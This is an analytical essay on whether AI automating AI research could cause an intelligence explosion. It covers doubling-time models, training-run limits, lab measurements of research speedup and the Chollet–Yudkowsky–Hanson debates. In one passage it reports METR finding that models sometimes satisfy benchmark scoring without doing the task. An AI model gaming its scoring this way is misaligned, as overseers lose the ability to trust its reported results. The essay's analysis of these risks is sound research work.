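Chan and colleagues estimate the speed using a first doubling of 4.5 months, based on the recent growth of training efficiency from better software. In their main example, each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Nine doublings then take:

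4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, software is 512 times as efficient as at the start and is improving more than ten times as fast, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The 76% depends on the questionable λ of 1.40. With λ at 1 and the same r, the ratio is 82%, and progress reaches the tenfold pace after 12 doublings, or about 23 months. With λ at 0.3, the ratio is 94%, and reaching that pace takes about 40 doublings, or about six years.

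The timeline also depends on how long the first doubling takes. Doubling every 4.5 months means growing more than sixfold a year, whereas Epoch AI has estimated algorithmic progress at threefold a year, with an interval from twofold to sixfold. At threefold, the first doubling takes 7.6 months and the timeline grows from 17 months to 29. Slower progress would probably also mean a lower r, which would lengthen the timeline further or prevent the acceleration.

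The tenfold pace applies only to software. If software accounts for half of today's AI progress and growing computing power for the other half, making software progress ten times faster makes total progress 5.5 times faster. But the calculation starts at today's pace, whereas full automation might bring a sudden jump in speed.

### When a doubling is shorter than a training run

On the 17-month timeline, the third doubling takes about 79 days and the ninth about 15. Training a frontier model can take three months or more. From the third doubling on, a laboratory that began training a new model from scratch at the start of a doubling would not finish before the doubling was due to end. It might accumulate better algorithms in the meantime, but the old model would still be doing the research.

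Epoch AI examined 38 frontier language models and found that training time had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also estimated that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and that companies would reach this limit around 2027. A very long run does worse than one that starts later, because the later run can use better chips and algorithms. This reasoning comes from *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022), which put the limit at 14 to 15 months.

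The same reasoning implies that training runs should get shorter during an explosion. A longer run does more computing but starts with older methods. If progress is steady, the best length is about 1.44 times the time it takes efficiency to double. With software improving threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, their combined efficiency doubles about every six months. The best length is then 8.6 months, the same as Epoch AI's central estimate. If efficiency doubled every 15 days, the best length would be about 22 days.

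Shorter training runs offset some of the gains from better software, but not necessarily all. If efficiency rises 512-fold while training runs become nine times shorter, the last model still gets the equivalent of about 57 times as much training as the first.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, also concludes that retraining would slow an explosion without preventing it. In its spreadsheet model, an initial training run of 100 days makes the explosion take about three times as long, and more than ten months except under very extreme assumptions. An initial run of 30 days makes it take about twice as long, and more than seven months with the same exception. We can't multiply Chan and colleagues' 17 months by three, because the two models start from different assumptions.

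A laboratory could also avoid retraining from scratch. Chan and colleagues suggest improving the same model repeatedly after its main training, for example with more practice on difficult problems or better tools. Code that runs a finished model with less computing power needs no training, and lets the laboratory run more copies immediately. But Chan and colleagues don't know how far such methods can go. An agent might redesign the software around a fixed model in seconds, but Ord expects the gains to run out soon if the model itself doesn't improve.

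### Generation time

Ord defines the generation time as the time needed to go once round the loop, from one AI system to its improved successor. A loop that takes one month and doubles efficiency has the same doubling time as one that takes two months and quadruples it, but its generation time is half as long. The standard growth equation treats improvement as continuous, so it gives the same result for both loops.

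The difference matters for whether growth could reach infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a vertical asymptote. The table compares two imaginary series of AI systems, both starting with a capability of 2. In the first, each generation takes six months and squares the capability. In the second, each generation adds 1 to the capability but takes half as long as the one before.

| Generation | Fixed time: months elapsed | Fixed time: capability | Halving time: months elapsed | Halving time: capability |
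|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 12 | 16 | 9 | 4 |
| 3 | 18 | 256 | 10.5 | 5 |
| 4 | 24 | 65,536 | 11.25 | 6 |
| 10 | 60 | about 10³⁰⁸ | 11.99 | 12 |

In the series with fixed-length generations, capability grows very fast but is finite on every date. The other series reaches only 12 by its tenth generation, but infinitely many generations fit into its first year, so it passes every finite number before the year ends.

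Ord proves that capability can have a vertical asymptote only if it grows without limit and generation times shrink towards zero fast enough that their sum is finite. If the generations took 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, and so on (12 divided by the generation's number), their times would approach zero, but the total would still grow without limit. Larger improvements can't compensate for generation times that shrink too slowly.

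Any minimum generation time therefore rules out an asymptote, and Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. Some parts of the loop are very fast, but better training methods take months to develop, and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. AI might greatly shorten each of these steps without making any of them instantaneous.

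Continuous equations can also produce faster-than-exponential growth without an asymptote. If dA/dt equals *A*², *A* reaches infinity at a finite date. If dA/dt equals *A* × log *A*, it grows as a double exponential, in which the exponent grows exponentially. Starting from 10, *A* would be about 500 after one unit of time, 25 million after two and 10²⁰ after three, but never infinite. Ord suggests that this could happen if *A* counted the artificial researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of their number, because they learned a little from one another. Such growth requires a fairly special formula in continuous equations, but it becomes the normal form of faster-than-exponential growth once generations have a minimum length.

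Ord thinks progress could plausibly go through three phases. It would accelerate while AI shortens the time each generation takes, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once that time can't get any shorter, and level off as the technology approaches a ceiling. Even the steady phase could be extremely fast. If each generation took 15 days and doubled efficiency, a year would bring about 24 doublings, or a 17-million-fold improvement.

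### Mistaking a model's infinity for a forecast

Taken literally, the example with the 76% ratio implies infinite progress after 4.5 ÷ 0.24, or just under 19 months, less than two months after it passes the tenfold pace. That date is not a realistic forecast. Chan and colleagues say infinite progress is impossible because some problems must be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

A good way to catch the mistake is to look at what the model implies shortly before the infinity. In this example, the twentieth doubling takes about 18 hours and the thirtieth a little over an hour. No laboratory could design, train and test a new generation of AI in an hour, so the equation must have stopped describing reality well before then. It might still describe the first five or ten doublings accurately.

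Growth can keep accelerating without reaching an asymptote, a date at which it would become infinite. Suppose a measure of AI capability rose by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If this pattern continued, capability would be about 310 times its starting level after a year, but it would still be finite at every later date. Ord adds that without strong assumptions about the equation that describes growth, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an asymptote, because its existence depends on growth at levels that nobody has reached yet.

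A measure of AI performance can also go to infinity without the system becoming infinitely intelligent. A system that fails one task in ten attempts ten tasks per failure on average. If it fails one in 1,000, the figure is 1,000, and if it never fails, the figure is infinite, which means only that the system is perfectly reliable at those tasks. Ord points out that METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like this, so even an infinite horizon wouldn't show that a system was creative or could keep learning on the job.

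Efficiency is a similar case, because the amount of AI labour could explode without AI becoming more intelligent. Ord regards models of a labour explosion as something like a lower bound, since a laboratory could also use its artificial researchers to make AI more intelligent. But he doubts that even unlimited computing power would make current systems excel at tasks where nobody has a clear way to score their answers.

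### How much software can improve

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, asks how much progress would happen before software reached its limits. They ran many simulations with values drawn from three ranges:

- The initial jump in the speed of software progress after full automation: 2-fold to 32-fold.
- The returns to research effort, r: 0.4 to 3.6.
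- The total improvement possible before software reaches its limit: a factor of 10⁶ to 10¹⁶.

They concluded that an explosion had about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into that time. A year of progress means the amount that better software and growing computing power have together produced in a year recently, but in the simulations all of it comes from better software.

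Rough arithmetic with middling values helps explain the result. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the combined gain from larger training runs and better algorithms at more than tenfold a year. At tenfold a year, three years of progress requires a thousandfold improvement in software, or ten doublings. If software normally improves threefold a year and automation makes this eight times faster, the first doubling takes about four weeks. With r at 1.2 and λ at 0.3, each doubling is only about 3% shorter than the last. Ten doublings then take about eight months, and the 33 doublings needed for ten years of progress take about 19 months. In this example, the initial eightfold speedup contributes much more than the later acceleration.

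The ceiling matters most for the larger explosions. If a year of progress means a tenfold improvement, a ceiling of 10⁶ allows only six years' worth, however quickly the researchers work, and a ceiling of 10¹⁶ allows sixteen. If every power of ten in the range were equally likely, the ceiling alone would rule out ten years' worth of progress in 40% of the simulations. It could also stop the slowest of the earlier timelines, in which λ is 0.3 and there is no initial jump, from reaching a tenfold pace, because the 40 doublings needed would improve software about a trillionfold (10¹²).

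Researchers can get some idea of how much more efficient AI software could become by comparing it with the brain. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ calculations a second, it does about 10²⁴ in its first 30 years. If the first model able to automate AI research took 10²⁸ calculations to train, software would have to become 10,000 times more efficient to learn with as few calculations as a person. The comparison is very rough, partly because nobody knows how many calculations a brain does.

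The brain may not be the limit on efficiency, since evolution had to make it fit inside a skull and run on very little energy. Davidson asked various people how software might become more efficient than the brain and how large the gains could be, then had others review the results. He describes these estimates as especially speculative and has accepted that the true uncertainty is much greater than the simulations allow. A wider range would make extremely large explosions more likely but would also include ceilings lower than 10⁶.

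An explosion might stop well short of the best possible software. Ord notes that even an optimal neural network, the type of system behind today's models, could be far inferior to a design nobody has found. Training data may also lack the information needed for certain skills, and the first AI systems to do AI research might have weaknesses that prevent them from finding the next important idea. Two explosions could therefore end at very different levels, depending on the systems that started them.

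Better chips would raise what AI can do even after software reached its ceiling, though they would arrive at the speed of factories.

### Why science and the economy could lag behind

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade. They estimate that the number of AI systems companies can run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows about 4%. Once AI research effort matched human effort, the total would start to grow very fast.

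Their conclusion needs to be scaled down considerably because research speeds up less than proportionally as more researchers work in parallel. With λ at 0.3, a 25-fold increase in researchers makes research only 2.6 times faster. A tenfold speed-up requires about 2,000 times as many researchers, which would take almost two and a half years of 25-fold annual growth, before we allow for ideas becoming harder to find. A century of progress in a decade is possible on their figures, but only if research can use all those extra researchers and nothing else holds it back.

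MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a smaller speed-up in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development and particle physics. Suppose a new drug takes three years to design and seven to test. Even if AI could design it in a day, it would still take seven years to reach patients. AI might design ten times as many drugs, so more would reach patients each year after the first seven, but hospitals would need enough staff and volunteers to test them all.

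Putting a discovery to use can take longer than making it. Chan and colleagues observe that AI could speed up the design of vaccines, but people would still have to manufacture them and give them to each patient. New technologies may also need regulatory approval or specialised materials that no factory yet produces in quantity.

People would have to make decisions about all this at roughly their present speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the problem by imagining the past century's technology developing as it did while people were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. An AI adviser could prepare a minister's options in seconds, but a parliament that met twice a year would still have only two chances a year to act on them.

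## Reading the measurements from AI laboratories

The timelines discussed so far start when AI can do AI research without people, which no laboratory claims to have achieved. But Anthropic and OpenAI now publish figures on how much of their research AI does, and in autumn 2026 outside researchers examined Anthropic's internal data. These figures measure different things. AI could do a growing share of the work without making researchers much faster, and faster researchers wouldn't necessarily produce better models sooner. An intelligence explosion also requires each improvement in the models to speed up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the next one.

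### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged (accepted into its shared codebase) in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

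AI can do a rising share of the work without speeding up research much, though the first is often mistaken for the second. If writing code takes up a quarter of a research project's time and AI instantly writes 80% of the code, the project takes 80% as long as before, so research goes 1.25 times as fast. Raising AI's share to 90% would increase this only to 1.29 times. The share can even rise without saving any time. If an engineer still writes 100 lines a day and Claude adds 400 lines of tests that nobody would otherwise have written, AI writes 80% of the new code but saves the engineer no time. Measuring how long a whole project takes, from the first idea to a better model, avoids this mistake.

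Anthropic also has an index of the AI research that Claude "leads", which rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and Claude still works under human supervision when it "leads". The futurist Ramez Naam points out that on Anthropic's chart, Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research tasks but completes none of them autonomously. The rise is a big change in how people at Anthropic work, but the index doesn't measure how much sooner they finish.

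OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction that would each take a skilled researcher a few days. In OpenAI's own data, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully required human help. Naam notes that even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without help only 86% of the time. If failures were independent, a chain of 20 such tasks, which would take a person less than five hours, would succeed without help about 5% of the time.

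*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on whole research projects. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, were given the research questions of two unpublished papers, so they couldn't have read the answers. They did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and authors may judge someone else's answer to their own question harshly. But the outcome fits OpenAI's data, in which AI does a lot of the work and people still have to rescue or redirect much of it.

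### Benchmark hours and office hours

METR's time horizon gives a much more favorable picture of how long AI can work alone. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR estimated that the best public models of early 2026 had a horizon of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 61 hours. At an 80% success rate, the horizon was only about an hour and a half.

METR thought the companies' internal models had probably reached a time horizon of 16 hours or more at a 50% success rate. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so this is roughly the most the test can measure. Models also sometimes satisfy the scoring without doing the job. When METR reviewed the apparent successes on tasks of more than eight hours, it judged at least 16% of them illegitimate.

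Naam compares these horizons with OpenAI's research tasks. He uses a rule of thumb from Epoch AI to estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol should succeed 80% of the time on benchmark tasks about four hours long. Inside OpenAI, the corresponding length was about 15 minutes, one-sixteenth as long. The July figure was similar to the average for the year's first seven months.

The two sets of tasks aren't alike, as Naam acknowledges, so the factor of 16 has no precise meaning. A benchmark task comes with complete instructions and an automatic check, while a researcher's request may leave out important details. The flat trend is also hard to interpret, because if researchers hand over harder work whenever the models improve, the success rate could stay the same while AI becomes more useful. OpenAI could check this by giving each new model the same set of past requests. Until it does, its data are good evidence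 that benchmark horizons overstate how long AI can do research unaided, but weak evidence that AI's contribution has stopped growing.

### What researchers say about their own speed

Companies also ask staff how much faster AI makes them. In a METR survey of technical workers in early 2026, the answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Anthropic's staff reported about four times for Claude Mythos Preview in April. By October, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model put the figure at around 12 on average, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

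The figure of 12 comes from informal polls on Slack, the office messaging service. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers it very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's speed isn't the same as the company's. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its sample size, its coarse questions and the way it framed them.

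People are also bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In a METR experiment in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. AI tools are much better now, so the slowdown is out of date, but the gap between belief and measurement is still a good reason to distrust self-reported numbers. The increase from one survey to the next may be more informative if the company asks the same people the same question, which it may not do in an informal poll.

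### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The most direct evidence is about how fast the models are improving. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Its researchers spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's data on training, computing power, staffing and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score for a model's general capability.

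Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speedup, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra progress, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

If METR is right about training compute, software progress must have sped up by more than 1.9 times. Suppose better software and growing computing power each supplied half of Anthropic's progress before October 2025, and computing power still contributes as much per year as it did then. Software would have to be improving about 2.8 times as fast as before for total progress to be 1.9 times as fast.

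*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the real improvement. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the years METR used for comparison, which would make an ordinary year look like an acceleration.

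Much of the case rests on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. The internal models make that argument much harder to defend. They raised the estimate to 1.9, from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with Claude Haiku 5.5.

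Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. That is a reasonable motive, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement about evidence that METR itself found ambiguous.

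Some critics think spending explains more of the acceleration than METR allows. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, mentions the objection that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing even faster than its models' capabilities. This is consistent with METR's confident finding, which covers only *training* compute. Anthropic may also have bought much more computing power for experiments and for running AI models as researchers. If so, part of the acceleration depended on a growing supply of chips, and that part would fade if new chips stopped arriving.

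### The public trend

The industry as a whole shows much less acceleration over the same period. On Epoch AI's public index, the best score rose from 150 in August 2025, with GPT-5, to 167 in September 2026, with GPT-6 Astra. That is about 16 points a year, compared with a trend of about 14 since September 2024. Progress at the public frontier was therefore perhaps 1.1 times as fast as the recent trend, a difference that noise in the scores could easily produce.

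Anthropic could have accelerated even if the industry didn't. It may be ahead in using AI for research, and its best models are unreleased. It may also have been catching up, since a company that starts behind the frontier can improve faster than the frontier by adopting methods that others have already shown to work. METR's figure is lower, at 1.4, when other companies' models are included, which fits any of these explanations.

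An earlier acceleration is better established. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People found that method, and it could have produced the same jump even if AI had contributed nothing to the research. A faster trend is evidence for the feedback loop only after someone has ruled out other causes, as METR tried to do.

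### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Whether the number is 1.9 or 2 matters to Anthropic because of how its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, defines "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" this definition. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the investigation, thinks the company has already met it.

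The company had been more cautious in public, announcing in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, which METR read, the company called an overall speed-up of more than twofold plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

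The interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the true figure could be above or below 2. The threshold is also a speed of progress, and an intelligence explosion depends on whether that speed keeps rising. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. But a laboratory that doubles its pace once and then stays there will make two years of progress, at the old pace, every year. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

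### The fifteen percent test

Cunningham and colleagues try to work out whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself. They multiply the elasticities of its three steps:

1. *How much does software efficiency respond to research effort?* Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so has research effort, so they set this at 1. (It plays the same role as r.)
2. *How much does capability respond to efficiency?* A model's ECI score rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows 2.7-fold. Assuming that better algorithms are worth as much as more computing power, one extra point requires roughly 15% more efficiency.
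3. *How much does research effort respond to capability?* They have almost no direct evidence for this, so they solve for the value that would make the acceleration sustain itself.

For the loop to sustain itself, each one-point improvement in a model has to make research at least 15% more productive. When efficiency rises by 15%, the next ideas are harder to find, and with an r of 1 it takes 15% more research effort to keep efficiency growing at the same rate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the loop would have been self-sustaining if switching to Opus 4.8 had made Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

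To see whether the actual gains were that large, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, which scores 16 points lower. Studies at that time hadn't established that AI made engineers faster, so they set the starting uplift at 1. For the end point, they use the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview. The sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09, so each point raised the uplift by about 9%. At 15% per point, the uplift would have been more than ninefold.

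Even 9% is probably too high. The fourfold figure is self-reported, and it covers only people's work, which is one part of research. If labour accounts for a third of research effort and computing power for the rest, making people four times as productive raises total effort only 1.6-fold (the cube root of 4). That lowers the estimate to about 3% per point.

Another proposed method avoids surveys. Older estimates of the trade-off between better models and more computing power imply that one extra ECI point is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of a model. How much this raises total research effort depends on the share of the research budget spent on running AI. If the share is a tenth, one point adds between 1.5% and 3%. For one point to add 15%, the share would have to be half the budget on the higher estimate and all of it on the lower one. No company publishes its share.

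However, these are averages over a long period, and the latest models may add much more per point than earlier ones did. Cunningham and colleagues observe that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 increased research productivity far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which could barely help with research. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. It probably would not have reallocated so much compute unless the models had become more useful.

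Taken at face value, Anthropic's polls might pass the test. At the threshold of 15% per point, uplift doubles in about five points. Staff rated the uplift from Mythos 5 at about six and later rated an internal model at 12. If the internal model scores less than five points above Mythos 5, the gain per point exceeds the threshold. A Slack poll is too weak to support a conclusion, but the example shows how quickly the verdict could change.

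The threshold is also uncertain. With the highest estimate of software progress, tenfold a year, it would fall to about 7%, below the 9% inferred from staff reports.

### Naam's case against an explosion

Naam argued in September that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' numbers imply a similar gap if running AI takes a tenth of the research budget, because 1.5% to 3% per point is then a tenth to a fifth of what the loop needs.

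Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises the rest of Naam's case. He argued that OpenAI's data show AI can automate only short stretches of research, and that returns to research diminish. Each gain in capability should therefore add less speed than the last, and continued acceleration would take exponentially more computing power and money. He also saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating.

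METR's investigation has since weakened that last argument, at least for Anthropic. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress costs more than the last. They also estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. METR's finding doesn't contradict their point about cost, because a company can progress twice as fast and still pay more for each step.

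Dwarkesh Patel, who gives the main reply to Naam, thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from failing at simple addition to solving famous open problems in about three years. He argues that in both fields a model can practise thousands of times on problems with checkable answers, and that persistence and wide reading uncover many easy gains. He expects an automated researcher to do about 50 times as much work per week as a person, because it works about ten times as fast and never stops. This is plausible for tasks like making training code run faster. It is less convincing for choosing a research direction, where it may take months to check whether the choice was right. Also, 50 times as much work wouldn't make research 50 times as fast if experiments still had to wait for chips.

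Naam disagrees with Chan and colleagues less than it seems, because they are describing the loop at different stages. Naam's factor of five to ten comes from current data, when people still do or supervise most of the research. Chan and colleagues ask what would happen once AI did all of it. The loop would get stronger as AI did more of the research. If running AI rose from a tenth of the research budget to two-thirds, with experiments taking the rest, one ECI point would add 10% to 20%, a range that includes the 15% threshold, instead of 1.5% to 3%.

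So even if today's loop is five to ten times too weak to be self-sustaining, automation could still make it strong enough. Naam doubts that even fully autonomous research would cause runaway acceleration, but the loop's present strength can't establish this. His conclusion depends on the argument from diminishing returns, and the estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. His data are better evidence about timing, because they make it unlikely that a self-sustaining acceleration was already under way in mid-2026.

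### What 25 researchers expected

Interviews give some idea of how people in the field see the question. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, who were the ones that agreed out of 182 invited. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered whether AI would automate AI research, how companies would use such systems, what the risks were, and what rules should follow.

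Seventeen of the 25 described a similar path, from coding assistants to systems that handle parts of a project and then to autonomous researchers. They disagreed about what would happen after that, when it would happen, and how governments should respond. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at frontier companies. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

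That count measures concern, and people can worry about something they consider unlikely. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reported that all but two of the 25 said automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. The paper itself says only that all but two were comfortable discussing, or at least speculating about, an explosion as if it were the natural result of automation.

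We can't infer from this sample what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", eight through related conference workshops and ten through recommendations and personal contacts, so people who already took the idea seriously were more likely to be asked. They used Claude to help classify the answers for the paper's charts. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, just before the period in which METR found the acceleration at Anthropic.

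Half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models that can do AI research in-house, and only a fifth expected a public release. Some thought that releasing such a model would help competitors, and others that the computing power would be more useful for the company's own research. If companies do keep these models in-house, public scores will lag further behind the models that are doing the research, and outsiders will depend on investigations like METR's to learn how fast those models are improving.

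## Judging whether one general model is needed

METR measured the progress of a whole company, including its staff, its chips and many copies of several models. None of those models improved itself alone. An intelligence explosion might also come from one laboratory's many systems, or from an economy in which companies build on one another's AI. If a group of narrower systems can do the research, an explosion could start before anyone has built general AI. But one company's general model wouldn't be enough if only a whole economy can do the research.

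An agent is a running copy of a model with a task, some tools and its own notes. A thousand agents can run on the same model, so an argument for many agents is not necessarily an argument against one general model. Something that looks like one assistant may also pass its work among several models.

### Civilisations and single brains

François Chollet, the AI researcher who later created the ARC-AGI tests, argued in 2017 that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Yudkowsky quoted and answered his essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.)

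Chollet argues that most of our problem-solving ability lies outside our brains, in books, computers, mathematics and science. Children who grow up without human company don't develop human abilities, and a gifted person 10,000 years ago had no writing and little knowledge to work with. He thinks no individual could build an AI more intelligent than a person, although billions of people might over a very long time. Like any of us, a superhuman AI would contribute something to civilisation, and civilisation would build the next AI. On this view, civilisation has been improving itself for millennia, and better brains won't change the nature of that process.

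The science fiction writer Ted Chiang took a similar position in The New Yorker in 2021, writing that recursive self-improvement happens "at the level of human civilization as a whole". *Until Its Time Comes*, a critical reply to his article, mostly accepts that point. Chiang also gave an example of self-improvement that stops almost at once. A compiler is a program that translates other programs into machine code, and a good one makes them run faster. If programmers write a better compiler and run it on its own source code, they get a compiler that works faster. A second pass produces the same machine code as the first, so the next improvement has to come from a programmer with a new idea.

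The compiler example shows that a program can improve itself without starting a loop of further improvements. But a compiler is a poor comparison for an AI researcher because it applies a fixed list of techniques, while a researcher looks for new ones.

Yudkowsky's main counterexample to Chollet is AlphaGo Zero. People had built up their knowledge of Go over many centuries, and even the most talented player couldn't have reinvented it alone. AlphaGo Zero surpassed that knowledge in three days without studying any human games. So one system can sometimes get much further than a whole civilisation, and anyone who believes this can't happen in AI design has to explain how AI design differs from Go.

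AI research plausibly differs from Go because practice at Go is free and unlimited, while AI research needs expensive experiments, some of which take months. AlphaGo Zero also got better only at playing Go, and DeepMind's researchers still had to design the Go programs. The example refutes Chollet's general rule but doesn't settle whether AI design is an exception to it.

Yudkowsky also cites a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who discussed their moves on an online forum, led by four chess masters. He concludes that human brains combine very inefficiently, because speech carries so little information, and that a system wouldn't need a thousand times the processing power of one brain to outdo a thousand people. But the crowd chose its moves by vote, which wastes good ideas that only a few players have had, and a well-run laboratory organises people much better.

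Chollet claimed that brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. In reply, Yudkowsky imagined researchers who think 1,000 times faster but can't do new physics or biology experiments. He guessed that AI progress might speed up only 50-fold, which would still be an enormous change. Applying Forethought's exponent for faster thinking to the same 1,000-fold speedup gives about 32-fold. Both figures are guesses, but they show how someone can accept severe bottlenecks and still expect a large acceleration.

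One can accept most of what Chollet and Chiang say and still expect an explosion, because an AI model can be copied. If only communities improve themselves, a developer can run many copies as a community whose members specialise, read one another's notes and criticise one another's results. Chollet blames the slow pace of science partly on long training and ever narrower specialities, and copies largely avoid both. Chiang thought we were a long way from building one human-equivalent AI, let alone the billions that a civilisation would require, but once a developer has built one, the number of copies it can run depends mainly on how many chips it has.

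Copies of one model wouldn't reproduce everything civilisation provides. They share blind spots, and they rely on people for electricity, chips and much of their data. Whether a community of copies could keep accelerating depends on how much progress it gets from additional research effort and on its bottlenecks, which arguments about lone brains don't cover.

An objection to a single self-improving mind may not apply to other kinds of intelligence explosion, though people often assume it does. Replacing "an AI" in the argument with "a company running a million AI researchers" can reveal this mistake. The comparison with a person raised outside human culture then becomes much weaker, but a shortage of computing power for experiments matters as much as before.

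### Hanson and Yudkowsky on who would pull ahead

The economist Robin Hanson had pressed a different objection since 2008. He and Yudkowsky argued about it in blog posts late that year and in person in June 2011, according to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky expected "a fast, local increase in capability". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him explaining that "fast" meant weeks or hours, and that the AI would become far smarter than anything else around. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says Hanson expected something more like the Industrial Revolution, in which many people improved many technologies and each invention gave others a starting point, as gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to the railway.

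Hanson accepted that growth could become very fast. In a 2008 article, *Economics of the Singularity*, he estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years among hunters, every 900 years among farmers and every 15 years since industrialisation. Growth became roughly 280 times faster with farming and 60 times faster with industry. Another speed-up of similar size would make the economy double every three weeks to three months. But he expected the whole economy to grow together, because useful innovations are numerous and mostly small, and companies buy, copy and build on what others produce. To pull far ahead, a single project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world.

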